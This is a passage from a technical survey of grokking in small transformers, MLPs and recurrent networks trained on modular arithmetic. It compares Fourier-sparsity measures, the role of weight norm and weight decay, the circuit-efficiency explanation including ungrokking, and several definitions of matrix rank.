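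The standard transformer is sparse in both senses. Its W_L uses five frequencies in total, and most neurons are each tied to one of them. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activity by products of sines and cosines of a single key frequency, which explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. In W_L, the columns for neurons that share a frequency contain almost only that frequency. For example, the columns for the 44 neurons with frequency 14 have no other appreciable component.

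For MLPs, researchers therefore usually compute the IPR of each neuron and then average over neurons. Gromov does this for the first-layer weights. Doshi and colleagues first average three IPRs for each neuron, one each for its weights from a, from b and to the answers. This average doesn't measure whether the three sets of weights have the same frequency. A neuron with frequency 3 in one set, 7 in the second and 11 in the third would get a perfect score but contribute nothing to the addition.

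The average can also hide two distinct groups of neurons. Doshi and colleagues trained MLPs on half of the pairs and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularization, the network memorized the wrong answers and still reached nearly 100% test accuracy. One group of its neurons had high IPR and the other had low IPR. When the researchers removed neurons in order of increasing IPR, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers but kept its test accuracy. Removing the neurons with the highest IPR first had the opposite effect. This is direct evidence that the periodic, high-IPR neurons did the addition and the others did the memorizing, at least in this design with squared activations.

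Weight decay moved most neurons into the high-IPR group. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, also led the network to ignore wrong answers, but it barely changed the distribution of IPR. Instead, it gave the low-IPR neurons small scaling factors. An unweighted average of IPR counts these scaled-down neurons as much as active ones, so it can stay low while the network's behaviour improves.

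### Competition between frequencies

The task does not require sparse weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network with squared activations that answers every input pair correctly without any Fourier sparsity, so something in training must favour the sparse solutions. One explanation concerns the path training takes, and another concerns the solution it reaches.

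He and colleagues, writing in February 2026, analyzed the path. At the start, each neuron's weights are a random mixture of all frequencies. For one frequency in one neuron, let r be the amplitude of the wave in the input weights and φ its starting point. Let s and ψ be the same quantities for the output weights. Because this network applies the same input weights to both numbers, the starting points cancel when ψ = 2φ. The mismatch is D = 2φ − ψ. While all weights are small, training changes the three quantities approximately as follows:

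dr/dt = 2P · r · s · cos D

ds/dt = P · r² · cos D

dD/dt = −P · (4s − r²/s) · sin D

These equations involve no other frequency or neuron, so each frequency grows independently. A frequency with a small mismatch grows immediately. If the mismatch is more than a quarter turn, cos D is negative and the amplitudes shrink until the starting points have rotated closer together. When r and s start out equal, D moves towards 0 under the third equation.

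Small differences at the start grow because the growth rate itself increases with amplitude. Suppose that D = 0 and r = √2 · s, a ratio that the equations preserve. Then ds/dt = 2P · s², which gives

s(t) = s_0 / (1 − 2P · s_0 · t)

This is faster than exponential growth. If two frequencies in the same neuron start with s_0 equal to 1 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, the second is 47% as large as the first when the first has grown tenfold, and 8% as large when the first has grown a hundredfold. Under exponential growth with a common rate, the second would stay at 90% of the first. The equations stop holding well before an amplitude becomes infinite, but they show how a neuron with many frequencies can end up with one.

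He et al. proved a version of this result. If all frequencies in a neuron start with the same amplitude *a*, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate with high probability, in a time proportional to log P / (P*a*). The proof assumes squared activations, very small starting weights and training on all pairs, so it does not cover the grokking set-up, in which some pairs are left out of training.

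The evidence for that case is experimental. He et al. trained a ReLU network on three quarters of the input pairs modulo 23, with weight decay 2. By the end of memorization, most neurons had a leading frequency, plus noise at the other frequencies. The leading frequency then kept growing, while weight decay removed the noise because only components that still lower the loss receive a gradient that offsets the shrinkage.

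With ReLU, even neurons that He and colleagues initialized with a single frequency picked up small components at multiples of it, such as three and five times the original in the input weights. The push towards r times the original frequency weakens roughly as 1/r². Some of the power outside the main frequency is therefore a by-product of ReLU rather than a remnant of memorization.

This competition happens inside each neuron, and different neurons start with different random weights. With enough neurons, every frequency should win in at least one of them, so the competition should produce sparse neurons but not a sparse matrix.

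### The solution with the largest margin

Morwani and colleagues instead derived the end point by asking which weights, for a fixed total size, maximize the smallest margin over all pairs. The margin is again the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong score. This question is relevant because of an earlier theorem: as a penalty on the size of the weights shrinks toward zero, the weights that minimize loss plus penalty approach the largest possible margin.

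Their network has one hidden layer with squared activations. For a prime P > 2 and at least 4(P − 1) neurons, they proved that every network with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each active neuron uses a single frequency in all three of its weight lists, with starting points that satisfy φ_1 + φ_2 = φ_3.
- Every one of the (P − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The first property comes from the way a neuron's weights multiply. A neuron's contribution to the average gap between the correct score and all the wrong ones is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three amplitudes, one from each weight list. The size limit applies to the sum of the squares of these amplitudes, so a frequency with a share q of that sum contributes at most an amount proportional to q^(3/2). The neuron can therefore contribute most by using a single frequency. If that maximum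 is 1, an even split between two frequencies gives at most 0.71, and an even split among five gives at most 0.45.

The second property comes from the highest wrong score, which the average ignores. In the earlier example modulo 7, a single frequency with weight 3 would give a margin of 1.13, while all three frequencies with weight 1 give 3.50. In an experiment modulo 23, He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons by hand, with fixed amplitudes, and varied the number of frequencies. The results also improved as frequencies were added, with an average loss of 1.64 for one frequency, 0.029 for four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for all 11.

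*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers. The proof requires 2^(2k−1) · (P − 1)/2 neurons, which equals 4(P − 1) for two numbers and quadruples with each additional number. For sums of four numbers modulo 47, a network with exactly this width (2,944 neurons) ended up with almost pure single-frequency neurons.

The theorem's setting differs from the usual grokking experiment in several ways. The theorem covers the full table, so there are no test pairs and memorizing gives no advantage. It describes the best possible weights, but not whether training reaches them or how long that takes. It also measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubes of the neurons' norms (the L_{2,3} norm), whereas ordinary weight decay corresponds to adding up the squares.

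The choice of norm affects how the network divides its weight among neurons. Doubling all the weights of a neuron with squared activation multiplies its output by eight. The cubed norm also rises eightfold, so one large neuron has no advantage over several small ones. The squared norm rises only fourfold, which favours a few large neurons and could leave some frequencies out. For a ReLU neuron, doubling the weights multiplies both the output and the squared norm by four, so large neurons again have no advantage. Morwani and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with the ordinary squared penalty. Typically, about 90% of each neuron's input power was at one frequency, close to the prediction. With squared activations and the L_{2,3} penalty, the figure was almost exactly 100%.

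The two explanations are linked at the start of training, since He et al. show that, while the weights are small, lowering the usual loss is approximately the same as raising the average margin. Neither explanation accounts for why the standard transformer keeps only five frequencies. For modulus 113, the theorem requires 448 neurons and the transformer has 512, so a shortage of neurons is not the obvious reason. But the theorem does not cover attention or an embedding matrix that all neurons share.

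### How sparse trained networks are

In Nanda and colleagues' network, W_E has six strong frequencies, but the network uses only five of them. If the strong frequencies were equal and the others zero, the Gini coefficient would be 0.89 with six strong frequencies and 0.91 with five. The extra frequency therefore barely changes the coefficient, which also doesn't show that the frequency is unused. By contrast, at most about 0.003% of W_L's power lies outside the five that the network uses.

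In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (March 2026), Manir and Rupa compared the embeddings of a transformer and two MLPs trained on arithmetic modulo 97. One MLP used ReLU and the other used GELU, a smoother activation function. The table includes their figures with the others. Some figures describe a whole matrix and others describe a single neuron, so only figures of the same kind can be compared.

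| Network | Power measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, modulo 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | Five key frequencies in W_L | over 99.99% |
| Transformer, modulo 97 (Manir and Rupa) | Top five in W_E | 98.5% |
| GELU MLP, modulo 97 (Manir and Rupa) | Top five in W_E | 74.7% |
| ReLU MLP, modulo 97 (Manir and Rupa) | Top five in W_E | 75.6% |
| ReLU MLP (Morwani and colleagues) | Strongest frequency in each neuron's input weights | about 90% |
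| Squared-activation MLP, L_{2,3} penalty (Morwani and colleagues) | Strongest frequency in each neuron's input weights | almost 100% |

An even spread over the 48 frequencies and the constant term would put about 10% in the top five, so all three of Manir and Rupa's embeddings are far from random. Manir and Rupa suggest that self-attention makes the transformer's solution sparser. Their comparison can't establish this because they ran each network only once, and the transformer also had a different optimizer and much stronger weight decay. The transformer's top five also include the constant term (frequency 0), which is the same for every number and so can't help tell numbers apart.

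The MLPs may have a lower figure because they use more than five frequencies, so it doesn't show that a quarter of their power is noise. Gromov's MLP can be compared with an exact solution, and its trained weights did differ from that solution. Their average IPR levelled off below the value for perfect waves even after test accuracy had reached 100%, although more data and longer training narrowed the gap.

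## The weight norm and why it usually falls

The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights, which measures of Fourier sparsity ignore. In many grokking experiments, the norm falls between memorization and generalization. But weight decay shrinks weights whatever the network is learning, so a falling norm doesn't by itself show that the network is learning to generalize.

### Total norm and norm per matrix

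The norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖W‖. For a network with matrices W_1, …, W_L, the total norm is

√(‖W_1‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²)

Studies differ in which parameters they include in the norm. Truong and colleagues count the embedding, hidden and output matrices but leave out the biases, the constants added to each neuron's input. Manir and Rupa include every parameter and divide the norm by the square root of the number of parameters. This gives the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, the typical size of one parameter.

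Large matrices dominate the total norm, so a large change in a smaller one, such as the embedding W_E, can have little effect on it. In the standard transformer, W_E has 14,464 of roughly 226,000 weights. If all weights had the same typical size, halving every weight in W_E would lower the total norm by only about 2%.

The norm can also fall without any change in what the network computes. Halving the weights into a ReLU neuron and doubling the weights out of it leaves the network's scores the same, provided the neuron has no bias. If the neuron's incoming norm was 4 and its outgoing norm was 1, both become 2, and its contribution to the squared weight norm falls from 17 to 8.

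### What weight decay does by itself

At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, and adds an update that depends on the loss. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the factor is 0.999, so the contribution of the initial weights shrinks to 37% after 1,000 steps, 14% after 2,000 and 2% after 4,000.

The current weights are the sum of what remains of the initial weights and what training has added. Suppose the initial weights have norm 10 and shrink to norm 1.35 by step 2,000, while training adds a perpendicular component that reaches norm 5. The total norm falls from 10 to √(1.35² + 5²) = 5.2, even though the learned component has only grown.

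Mehendale and Chopra trained transformers with these settings. The networks fitted their training data within 250 steps, and those that grokked reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. By step 6,500, the random initial weights had decayed to 0.15% of their starting values. Much of the early fall in norm in such networks comes from this decay.

The speed of this passive decay depends on ηλ. Passive decay explains little about the main MLP in the same study, where ηλ is 0.00001, because it would by itself have shrunk the weights only to 88% of their initial values by the mean onset, around step 12,600.

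The idea that the norm governs grokking goes back to *Omnigrok* by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022). As Truong and colleagues summarize it, networks generalize in a region of moderate norm, and weight decay gradually brings a network with a larger norm into that region. If weight decay acted alone, the norm would shrink exponentially. At 0.1% per step, a network that starts at three times the target norm would reach it after about 1,100 steps. For a delay of 10,000 steps, it would have to start at about 22,000 times the target. Weight decay alone therefore cannot explain the long delays in the standard transformer, so the loss must be counteracting the decay of some of the weights.

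### Why memorizing takes more weight

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an explanation of which weights the loss holds up. Their argument has four premises:

1. After a network answers every training example correctly, larger logits still lower its loss. Larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay opposes, so training settles where the two balance.
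2. Circuits differ in efficiency, meaning how large their logits are for a given norm.
3. A generalizing circuit already answers any new training example, so its efficiency does not depend on the size of the training set. A memorizing circuit needs extra weight for almost every new example, so its efficiency falls.
4. The generalizing circuit forms more slowly than the memorizing one.

The second and third premises imply that there is a critical dataset size above which generalizing is more efficient than memorizing. Above this size, weight decay favours the generalizing circuit, and the delay occurs because that circuit forms slowly.

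A small calculation shows why the norm should fall when one circuit replaces the other. Suppose a circuit with norm p scores the correct answer 1 above each of the 112 wrong answers, and scaling its weights by c multiplies this margin by c², as in a two-layer ReLU network. Scaled to norm P, the circuit has a margin of (P/p)². Let training minimize the usual loss plus a penalty of 0.0005 P².

| Circuit | Norm p for a margin of 1 | Final norm | Final margin | Loss without the penalty |
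|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | 2 | 6.6 | 10.9 | 0.0020 |
| Generalizing | 1 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 0.0005 |

The more efficient circuit ends with almost half the norm, a larger margin and a lower loss. The training loss can therefore keep falling while the weights shrink.

Varma and colleagues checked this logic with a simulation in which both circuits were fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths. When the generalizing circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell late and the total norm fell too. Making the generalizing circuit less efficient kept the test loss high, and letting both circuits learn at the same speed removed the delay. These premises are enough to produce grokking, but the simulation could not show that real networks satisfy them.

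In one experiment, one-layer transformers were trained on addition modulo 113. Some were given random answers, which they could only memorize. Others were trained on large datasets and generalized, producing logits that consisted almost entirely of the waves cos(w_k(a+b−c)). To reach a given logit size, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to fit, but the generalizing networks did not. The norm needed also varied considerably between random seeds, and some memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than some generalizing ones. A low norm therefore does not identify a generalizing network, even if the network's logits are large.

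### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues also used the argument to predict behaviour that, as far as they knew, no one had reported. If the amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient, removing data should reverse grokking. They took networks that had learned the full addition table and continued training them on a small part of it. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. On the smallest datasets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. They called this ungrokking. The networks saw no new examples, so the collapse did not come from learning conflicting material.

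Ungrokking happened at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay tested. This was also predicted, because stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more without changing which one is more efficient. Ungrokking also occurred on many other arithmetic and group tasks, and for most of them the transition point again did not depend on weight decay. These results are good evidence for the efficiency argument, but they weaken the case for the norm as a sign of generalization, because weight decay favours whichever circuit needs less weight, and on a small dataset that is the memorizing circuit.

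Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might settle on a mixture. Varma and colleagues looked for such cases in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs. At least six ended with a late rise to partial test accuracy, which is called semi-grokking. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is, because the theory allowed such mixtures but did not require them.

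In one of these runs, which Varma and colleagues picked by hand, a network trained on 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs. The norm then dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that training had found a more efficient generalizing circuit.

The critical size also depends on how the network was trained. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs could end up at 70% test accuracy, while ungrokking led to the same accuracy at 800 to 1,000 pairs. The path of training affects which circuits a network finds, so the dataset alone does not determine the balance between them.

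In a randomly chosen ordinary run, the norm peaked around step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect. Between then and step 1,500 it fell, while both circuits' estimated contributions to the correct logit grew, so this part of the fall cannot come from weight moving from one circuit to the other. Varma and colleagues suggest that training was removing irrelevant weights. Passive decay would do this. With their default settings, it shrinks what remains of the initial weights from 82% to 22% of their original size over this period. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500.

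The theory's biggest gap, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that it relies on weight decay, while some networks grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar but weaker preference for efficient circuits.

### Shrinking at zero training loss

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) describes the period after memorization geometrically. Its simplest example is a model with two weights, ŷ = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, trained on the single fact 1 + 1 = 2. The model starts at (−1, 1) and within about ten steps fits the fact with weights close to (0, 2). Every point on the line w_1 + w_2 = 2 fits equally well. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along this line to about (1, 1), the point with the smallest norm. The norm falls from 2 to 1.41, and the model can now add any two numbers.

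Shrinking the weights helps here only because the intended rule happens to have the smallest norm. The same training example also fits the rule "double the second number". If that were the intended rule, the weights (0, 2) would already be correct, and the same fall in norm would make them wrong.

Musat proved a general version of this behaviour. Near the set of weights with zero training loss, the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to the set, so the loss keeps the weights close to the set but does not move them along it. Weight decay moves them along the set in the direction that lowers the norm fastest. The proof assumes a smooth network, squared-error loss, very small steps and weight decay close to zero. It does not cover the standard transformer's cross-entropy loss, which never reaches exactly zero with finite weights.

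In small ReLU networks trained on modular addition with squared error, Musat found that the weight updates aligned most closely with this direction during the grokking stage. Musat then isolated the effect in a simulation modulo 37. Each step computed the smallest second-layer weights that fitted all training pairs exactly, then changed the first layer to lower the total norm. Training loss stayed at zero, but test accuracy was at chance for the first 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000. Lowering the norm was therefore enough to produce generalization in this idealized network.

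### The norm at grokking onset

If norm reduction drives generalization, networks might generalize at similar norms. Truong and colleagues recorded the total norm of their MLP at the first step with at least 90% test accuracy:

| What they varied | Values | Norm at onset |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction (modulo 59) | 30%, 35%, 40%, 50%, 65% | 56.4, 55.9, 54.8, 55.1, 55.7 |
| Learning rate (weight decay 3) | Three values over a tenfold range | 48.9, 48.7, 49.1 |
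| Weight decay | 0.3, 1, 3 | 63, 55, 49 |
| Modulus | 29, 41, 59, 79, 97 | 42, 48, 55, 61, 67 |

For a given modulus and weight decay, the weight norm at the onset of grokking varies by only 1–2% across training fractions. The learning rate also hardly affects it, although the time to onset changed sevenfold over the range of learning rates. The norm at onset falls with stronger weight decay and rises with the modulus P, roughly as P^0.38, so there is no universal critical norm. Networks held at other norms also grokked in the same study, so a network does not have to reach this norm to grok.

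Manir and Rupa found a looser pattern in addition modulo 97. Across five networks of width 512, the RMS norm at 99% test accuracy averaged 0.0219, with a spread of 14.5%. They ran each network once and took measurements every 2,000 steps. A network of width 256 had a much higher norm, 0.0695.

The two results are compatible, because Manir and Rupa's comparison mixes architectures, optimizers and strengths of weight decay. Most of the spread comes from their two transformers, which had RMS norms of 0.0254 with weight decay 1 and 0.0160 with weight decay 5. This matches the effect of weight decay in Truong and colleagues' results. The three MLPs had RMS norms between 0.0219 and 0.0236, a spread of about 4%. Using the RMS norm also makes networks of different sizes look more alike. The transformers have about 2.8 times as many parameters as the MLPs, so at an equal RMS norm their total norm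 is about 1.7 times as large.

Manir and Rupa interpret the similar values as a threshold for generalization, and suggest that the activation function affects how fast the norm reaches that threshold. Their clearest example is a ReLU network that took 180,000 steps after memorization, compared with 26,000 for a GELU network with almost the same norm at onset. However, the GELU network also had twice the weight decay. With equal weight decay, it took 54,000 steps, so the activation function accounts for a factor of about three instead of seven.

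The shape of the norm's curve also makes the threshold interpretation harder to support. In all these runs, the norm fell quickly and then levelled off, and grokking came near the bottom of the fall. A network that spends a long time at nearly the same norm will have that norm when grokking begins, whatever triggers it. On a plateau, the norm is a poor guide to how much longer training will take.

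The regularity also weakened when Truong and colleagues trained an MLP on sparse parities, the task of Barak and colleagues. The norm at onset again depended on weight decay and hardly on the learning rate, but it also changed with the amount of training data.

### LayerNorm changes which norm matters

Many transformers include LayerNorm, which rescales a vector of activations to a fixed spread. Doubling the vector before LayerNorm leaves the output unchanged, so multiplying all the weights that produce the vector by the same factor changes their norm without changing the network's answers.

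The unembedding matrix comes after the final LayerNorm, so its size still sets the size of the logits. In a one-layer attention network with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at onset varied by 15–17% across training fractions, while the unembedding norm varied by only 3–5%. The unembedding norm also stayed within about 4% over a tenfold range of learning rates, but depended on weight decay and the modulus.

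Someone who tracked only this network's total norm would therefore miss the regularity. Nanda and colleagues' standard transformer has no LayerNorm, so its total norm is more meaningful. Manir and Rupa's transformers have LayerNorm, which may contribute to the spread in their figures.

### Networks that generalize while the norm grows

The most direct counterexamples in modular arithmetic are the squared-error MLPs of Mehendale and Chopra. These networks reached 95% test accuracy around step 12,700 both with the default weight decay of 0.01 and without weight decay. Without it, the norm of the first layer grew from 731 at step 20,000 to 1,252 at step 100,000. With the default weight decay, the norm also grew, but only to about 1,040.

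These increases came after the onset, so they do not show how the norm changed while the network was learning to generalize. But the starting weights were drawn from a standard Gaussian, which gives a first layer of this size a norm of about 158. The norm therefore more than quadrupled between the start of training and step 20,000, a period that includes the onset.

The set-up explains the growth. The network divides its output by the number of hidden neurons, and with random starting weights its outputs are typically below 0.002. The training target for the correct answer is 1, so the weights must grow considerably before the network can fit the data. At step 20,000, the median output for the correct answer was still only 0.60, and the loss was still increasing the norm. In Musat's analysis, the loss has already reached zero and no longer has this effect. Mehendale and Chopra also place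 their MLP outside Musat's conditions because its effective learning rate was very large late in training. Whether the norm falls therefore depends partly on how large the initial weights are compared with the size the task requires.

Rising norms also occur outside arithmetic. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes an MLP trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from weights eight times the usual size. Without weight decay, its norm increased throughout training, both while test accuracy rose to a peak around step 1,000,000 and when it later collapsed. With a weight decay of 0.01, the norm fell or stabilized. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks*, had earlier found grokking with rising norms on images and film reviews. According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha concluded that the norm is merely correlated with grokking.

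Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm*, induced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights. Truong and colleagues report that the ordinary norm often grew while these networks generalized. This fits a broader version of the efficiency argument, in which training favours the solution with the smallest penalty, whichever penalty is used. On this view, the weight norm matters only if training penalizes it, as weight decay does.

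*Grokking Tickets* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) tested whether a suitable norm is enough for generalization. It compared sparse subnetworks, which keep only some of a network's connections, with dense networks of the same norm. According to Truong and colleagues, the sparse subnetworks generalized faster. Two networks with equal norms can therefore be very different distances from generalizing, because the norm doesn't measure how weight is distributed across connections.

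### How precisely the norm can locate the transition

The norm is most useful in networks with weight decay and no LayerNorm, like the MLP of Truong and colleagues. An experimenter could record the norm at the onset of grokking in one run of such a network, then watch for the norm to approach that value in later runs with the same architecture, modulus and weight decay. The first run must already have grokked, and the experimenter needs test data to know when it did.

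Even then, the estimate is coarse. Modulo 59, the norm is 55.0 when test accuracy passes 80% and 54.2 when it passes 95%. This 1.5% drop is about as large as the variation in the norm at onset between training fractions. One can therefore tell from a norm of 55 that such a network is close to the transition, but not whether its test accuracy has already started to rise.

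## The rank of the embedding, unembedding and other matrices

The weight norm measures how large a network's weights are, but not how many independent directions they span. A network that adds with a few waves needs only a few directions in most of its matrices, so the rank of these matrices should fall as the random starting weights fade and the waves come to dominate. But trained matrices almost never have exactly low rank, so researchers use soft counts of rank instead, and these can differ severalfold on the same matrix.

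### Two directions per frequency

Every wave is a weighted sum of one cosine list and one sine list, so a neuron-logit map W_L that contains only K frequencies has the form

W_L = Σ_k (C_k u_kᵀ + S_k v_kᵀ)

where C_k lists the values of cos(w_k c) for the P possible answers c, S_k lists those of sin(w_k c), and u_k and v_k hold one number per neuron. Its rank is therefore at most 2K. The wave lists are perpendicular to one another, so the rank is exactly 2K unless one of the neuron lists is a weighted sum of the others.

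Fourier multiplication needs more than one direction per frequency, because cos(w_k c) is the same for c and P − c. With P = 113, a W_L made only of cosines would always give the answers 3 and 110 the same score, and an embedding made only of cosines would give the inputs 3 and 110 the same vector.

The predicted rank for five key frequencies is therefore 10. This matches the standard transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where ten sine and cosine vectors reproduce W_L to within 0.55%. The embedding W_E has a sixth strong frequency, so its predicted rank is 12, although the rest of the network hardly uses two of those directions.

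The prediction is weaker for the unembedding W_U. W_L is the product W_U W_out, so its rank cannot exceed that of either factor, but a low rank in W_L does not guarantee a low rank in W_U. W_U might contain many directions that W_out never writes to, and these would not affect W_L.

Weight decay favours low rank in such products. Mehendale and Chopra note that, for any two matrices A and B, ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² is at least twice the sum of the singular values of AB. Shrinking W_U and W_out therefore lowers the upper bound on the sum of W_L's singular values. For a product of a given Frobenius norm, using more directions increases this sum and so requires larger factors. For example, ten singular values of 1 sum to 10, while a hundred of 0.316, with the same sum of squares, sum to 31.6.

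### The same rule in a recurrent network

In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) found two directions per frequency in a recurrent network without attention. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. Rangamani trained one with a state of 256 numbers on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, and the trained network used six frequencies.

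Rangamani then kept only the strongest singular directions of each matrix and measured accuracy. The embedding, the unembedding and the matrix that feeds each symbol into the state each needed at least 12 directions to preserve 100% accuracy. Keeping only the remaining directions reduced accuracy to chance. In further runs with 30% to 70% of the pairs, the networks used six to eight frequencies, and the rank of these three matrices was always twice that number. The matrix that carries the state from one step to the next, however, needed 32 directions.

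Individual singular vectors match frequencies less reliably than the total count does. In the unembedding, the 12 singular vectors form six pairs, each dominated by one frequency, but in the embedding, the strongest component mixes frequencies 47 and 29. The singular value decomposition sorts directions by strength, and it can blend two frequencies if they are equally strong or if their vectors in the network's internal space are not perpendicular. This blending does not change the number of directions.

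The count of 12 also depends on the 100% accuracy threshold. Removing any one frequency from the unembedding left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, so a 99% threshold would have given ten directions or fewer.

### Effective rank and stable rank

The 12 directions that Rangamani's embedding needs account for only 85.4% of the sum of its singular values. The other 101 directions have small but nonzero singular values, so the exact rank would still be 113. Researchers therefore use formulas that give such directions less weight.

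The effective rank treats the singular values as shares of their sum:

s_i = σ_i / Σ σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ s_i ln s_i)

The expression inside the exponential is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when all the shares are equal. Mehendale and Chopra use this version, which goes back to Roy and Vetterli. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, squares the singular values first:

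t_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

squared effective rank = exp(−Σ t_i ln t_i)

Truong takes the squared form from *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024), which proposes penalizing spectral entropy during training so that networks use fewer dimensions.

The stable rank compares the sum of the squares with the largest square:

stable rank = Σ σ_i² / σ_1²

It never exceeds the exact rank. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) notes that a long tail of very small singular values hardly affects it.

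All three formulas give k for a matrix with k equal nonzero singular values, and multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change the result. They generally give different results when the nonzero singular values are unequal. For example, a matrix might have ten singular values of 1 and a hundred of 0.1. The larger values and the smaller values each add up to 10, so each larger value is 1/20 of the total and each smaller value is 1/200. The effective rank is therefore √(20 × 200), or about 63. After squaring, the larger values still add up to 10 but the smaller ones add up to only 1, so the squared effective rank is about 17. The stable rank is 11.

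The table also shows what happens to each count when the weak directions disappear, or when one of the ten strong singular values doubles.

| Measure | Ten of 1, a hundred of 0.1 | Weak directions removed | One strong value doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 110 | 10 | 110 |
| Effective rank | 63 | 10 | 59 |
| Squared effective rank | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| Stable rank | 11 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Directions that hold 99% of the squared total | 99 | 10 | 96 |

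Removing the weak directions lowers the effective rank by 84%, the squared effective rank by 40% and the stable rank by 9%. Doubling one strong value cuts the stable rank to 3.5, even though no direction is removed or weakened.

Studies that use different versions therefore cannot be compared by their rank values, or even by the percentage by which the rank falls, which is easy to miss because the versions share a name. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which also links grokking to low-rank weights in a transformer, uses "effective rank" for the entropy itself, without the exponential. For the matrix above, the entropy would be 4.1 before any normalization.

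The disagreement also occurs in trained networks. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, the effective rank of the first-layer matrix W_1 fell 9%, from 114 at step 20,000 to 104 at step 100,000. The matrix's average norm and largest singular value imply that its stable rank fell by almost half, from about 43 to about 24.

### Counting by accuracy and by outputs

None of these formulas shows whether the network needs a particular direction. To find out, Mehendale and Chopra replace a matrix by a version that keeps only its k strongest singular directions, leave the rest of the network alone and run it on test inputs. They count directions in two ways:

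- The accuracy count is the smallest k that preserves 99% of the network's test accuracy.
- The output count is the smallest k that keeps the outputs within 10% of the original ones. They measure the change as the norm of the difference between the two sets of outputs, divided by the norm of the original outputs.

For networks trained with cross-entropy, they first subtract the average score for each input, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Both counts can be used to check what a weight-only measure means, though they aren't weight-only measures themselves.

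The accuracy count can fall simply because the margins grow. Suppose a network's strong directions give the correct answer a score of 0.10 and a wrong answer 0.15, while its weak directions add 0.10 to the correct score and subtract 0.05 from the wrong one. The totals are 0.20 and 0.10, so the network needs the weak directions to get the answer right. Later in training, the strong directions give the correct answer 0.60. The network would then be right without the weak directions, so the accuracy count no longer includes them.

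However, removing the weak directions still changes the two scores by 0.10 and 0.05, exactly as before. This change is 50% of the size of the original outputs in the first case and 16% in the second, so the output count includes the weak directions in both cases.

Mehendale and Chopra found this pattern in their MLP, which has 128 hidden neurons with squared activations and learns addition modulo 97 with a squared-error loss. The figures are averages over 15 runs.

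| Step | Test accuracy | Median margin | Accuracy count | Output count | Effective rank of W_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 67% | 0.025 | 119 | 122 | 116 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0.470 | 65 | 122 | 114 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.611 | 89 | 127 | 104 |

Most of the narrowing happened after step 12,500, when test accuracy was 96% and the accuracy count was still about 110. By step 20,000 the accuracy count had dropped to 65, while the margin had more than quadrupled. The output count didn't fall, and it also stayed at about 122 or more on two other tasks, multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113. The output count is already 116 directions for an untrained network, and it is 123 for a network trained on random labels.

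At step 20,000, removing the 63 weakest directions changed the outputs considerably. The larger of the two parts of this change had a median length of 0.61, about the same as the correct answer's output. But the change was spread over 97 outputs, so it rarely made a wrong answer's output the highest, and accuracy stayed at 99%.

The later rise in the accuracy count comes from the squared activation. If the strong directions contribute h to a neuron's input and the weak ones contribute r, removing the weak ones changes the neuron's output by 2hr + r². The first term grows with h even if r stays the same. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the strongest 65 directions grew by about half, while the other 63 hardly changed. The effect of removing the weak directions roughly doubled, but the margin grew by only 30%. The final network would have 58% accuracy with only the strongest 65 directions.

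Over the same period, the effective rank fell because the largest singular values grew relative to the rest. The effective rank can therefore fall even as the number of directions the network needs for its answers grows.

### The trained transformer

Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, which follows the standard design but is trained on addition modulo 97, ends up with much lower rank than their MLP. The averages below are for the 14 of their first 15 runs that grokked. W_in is the matrix that feeds the MLP's neurons.

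| Matrix | Directions available | Accuracy count | Directions that hold 99% of the squared total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | 97 | 7.7 | 30.4 |
| W_U | 98 | 8.8 | 23.8 |
| W_in | 128 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| W_out | 128 | 8.7 | 11.8 |

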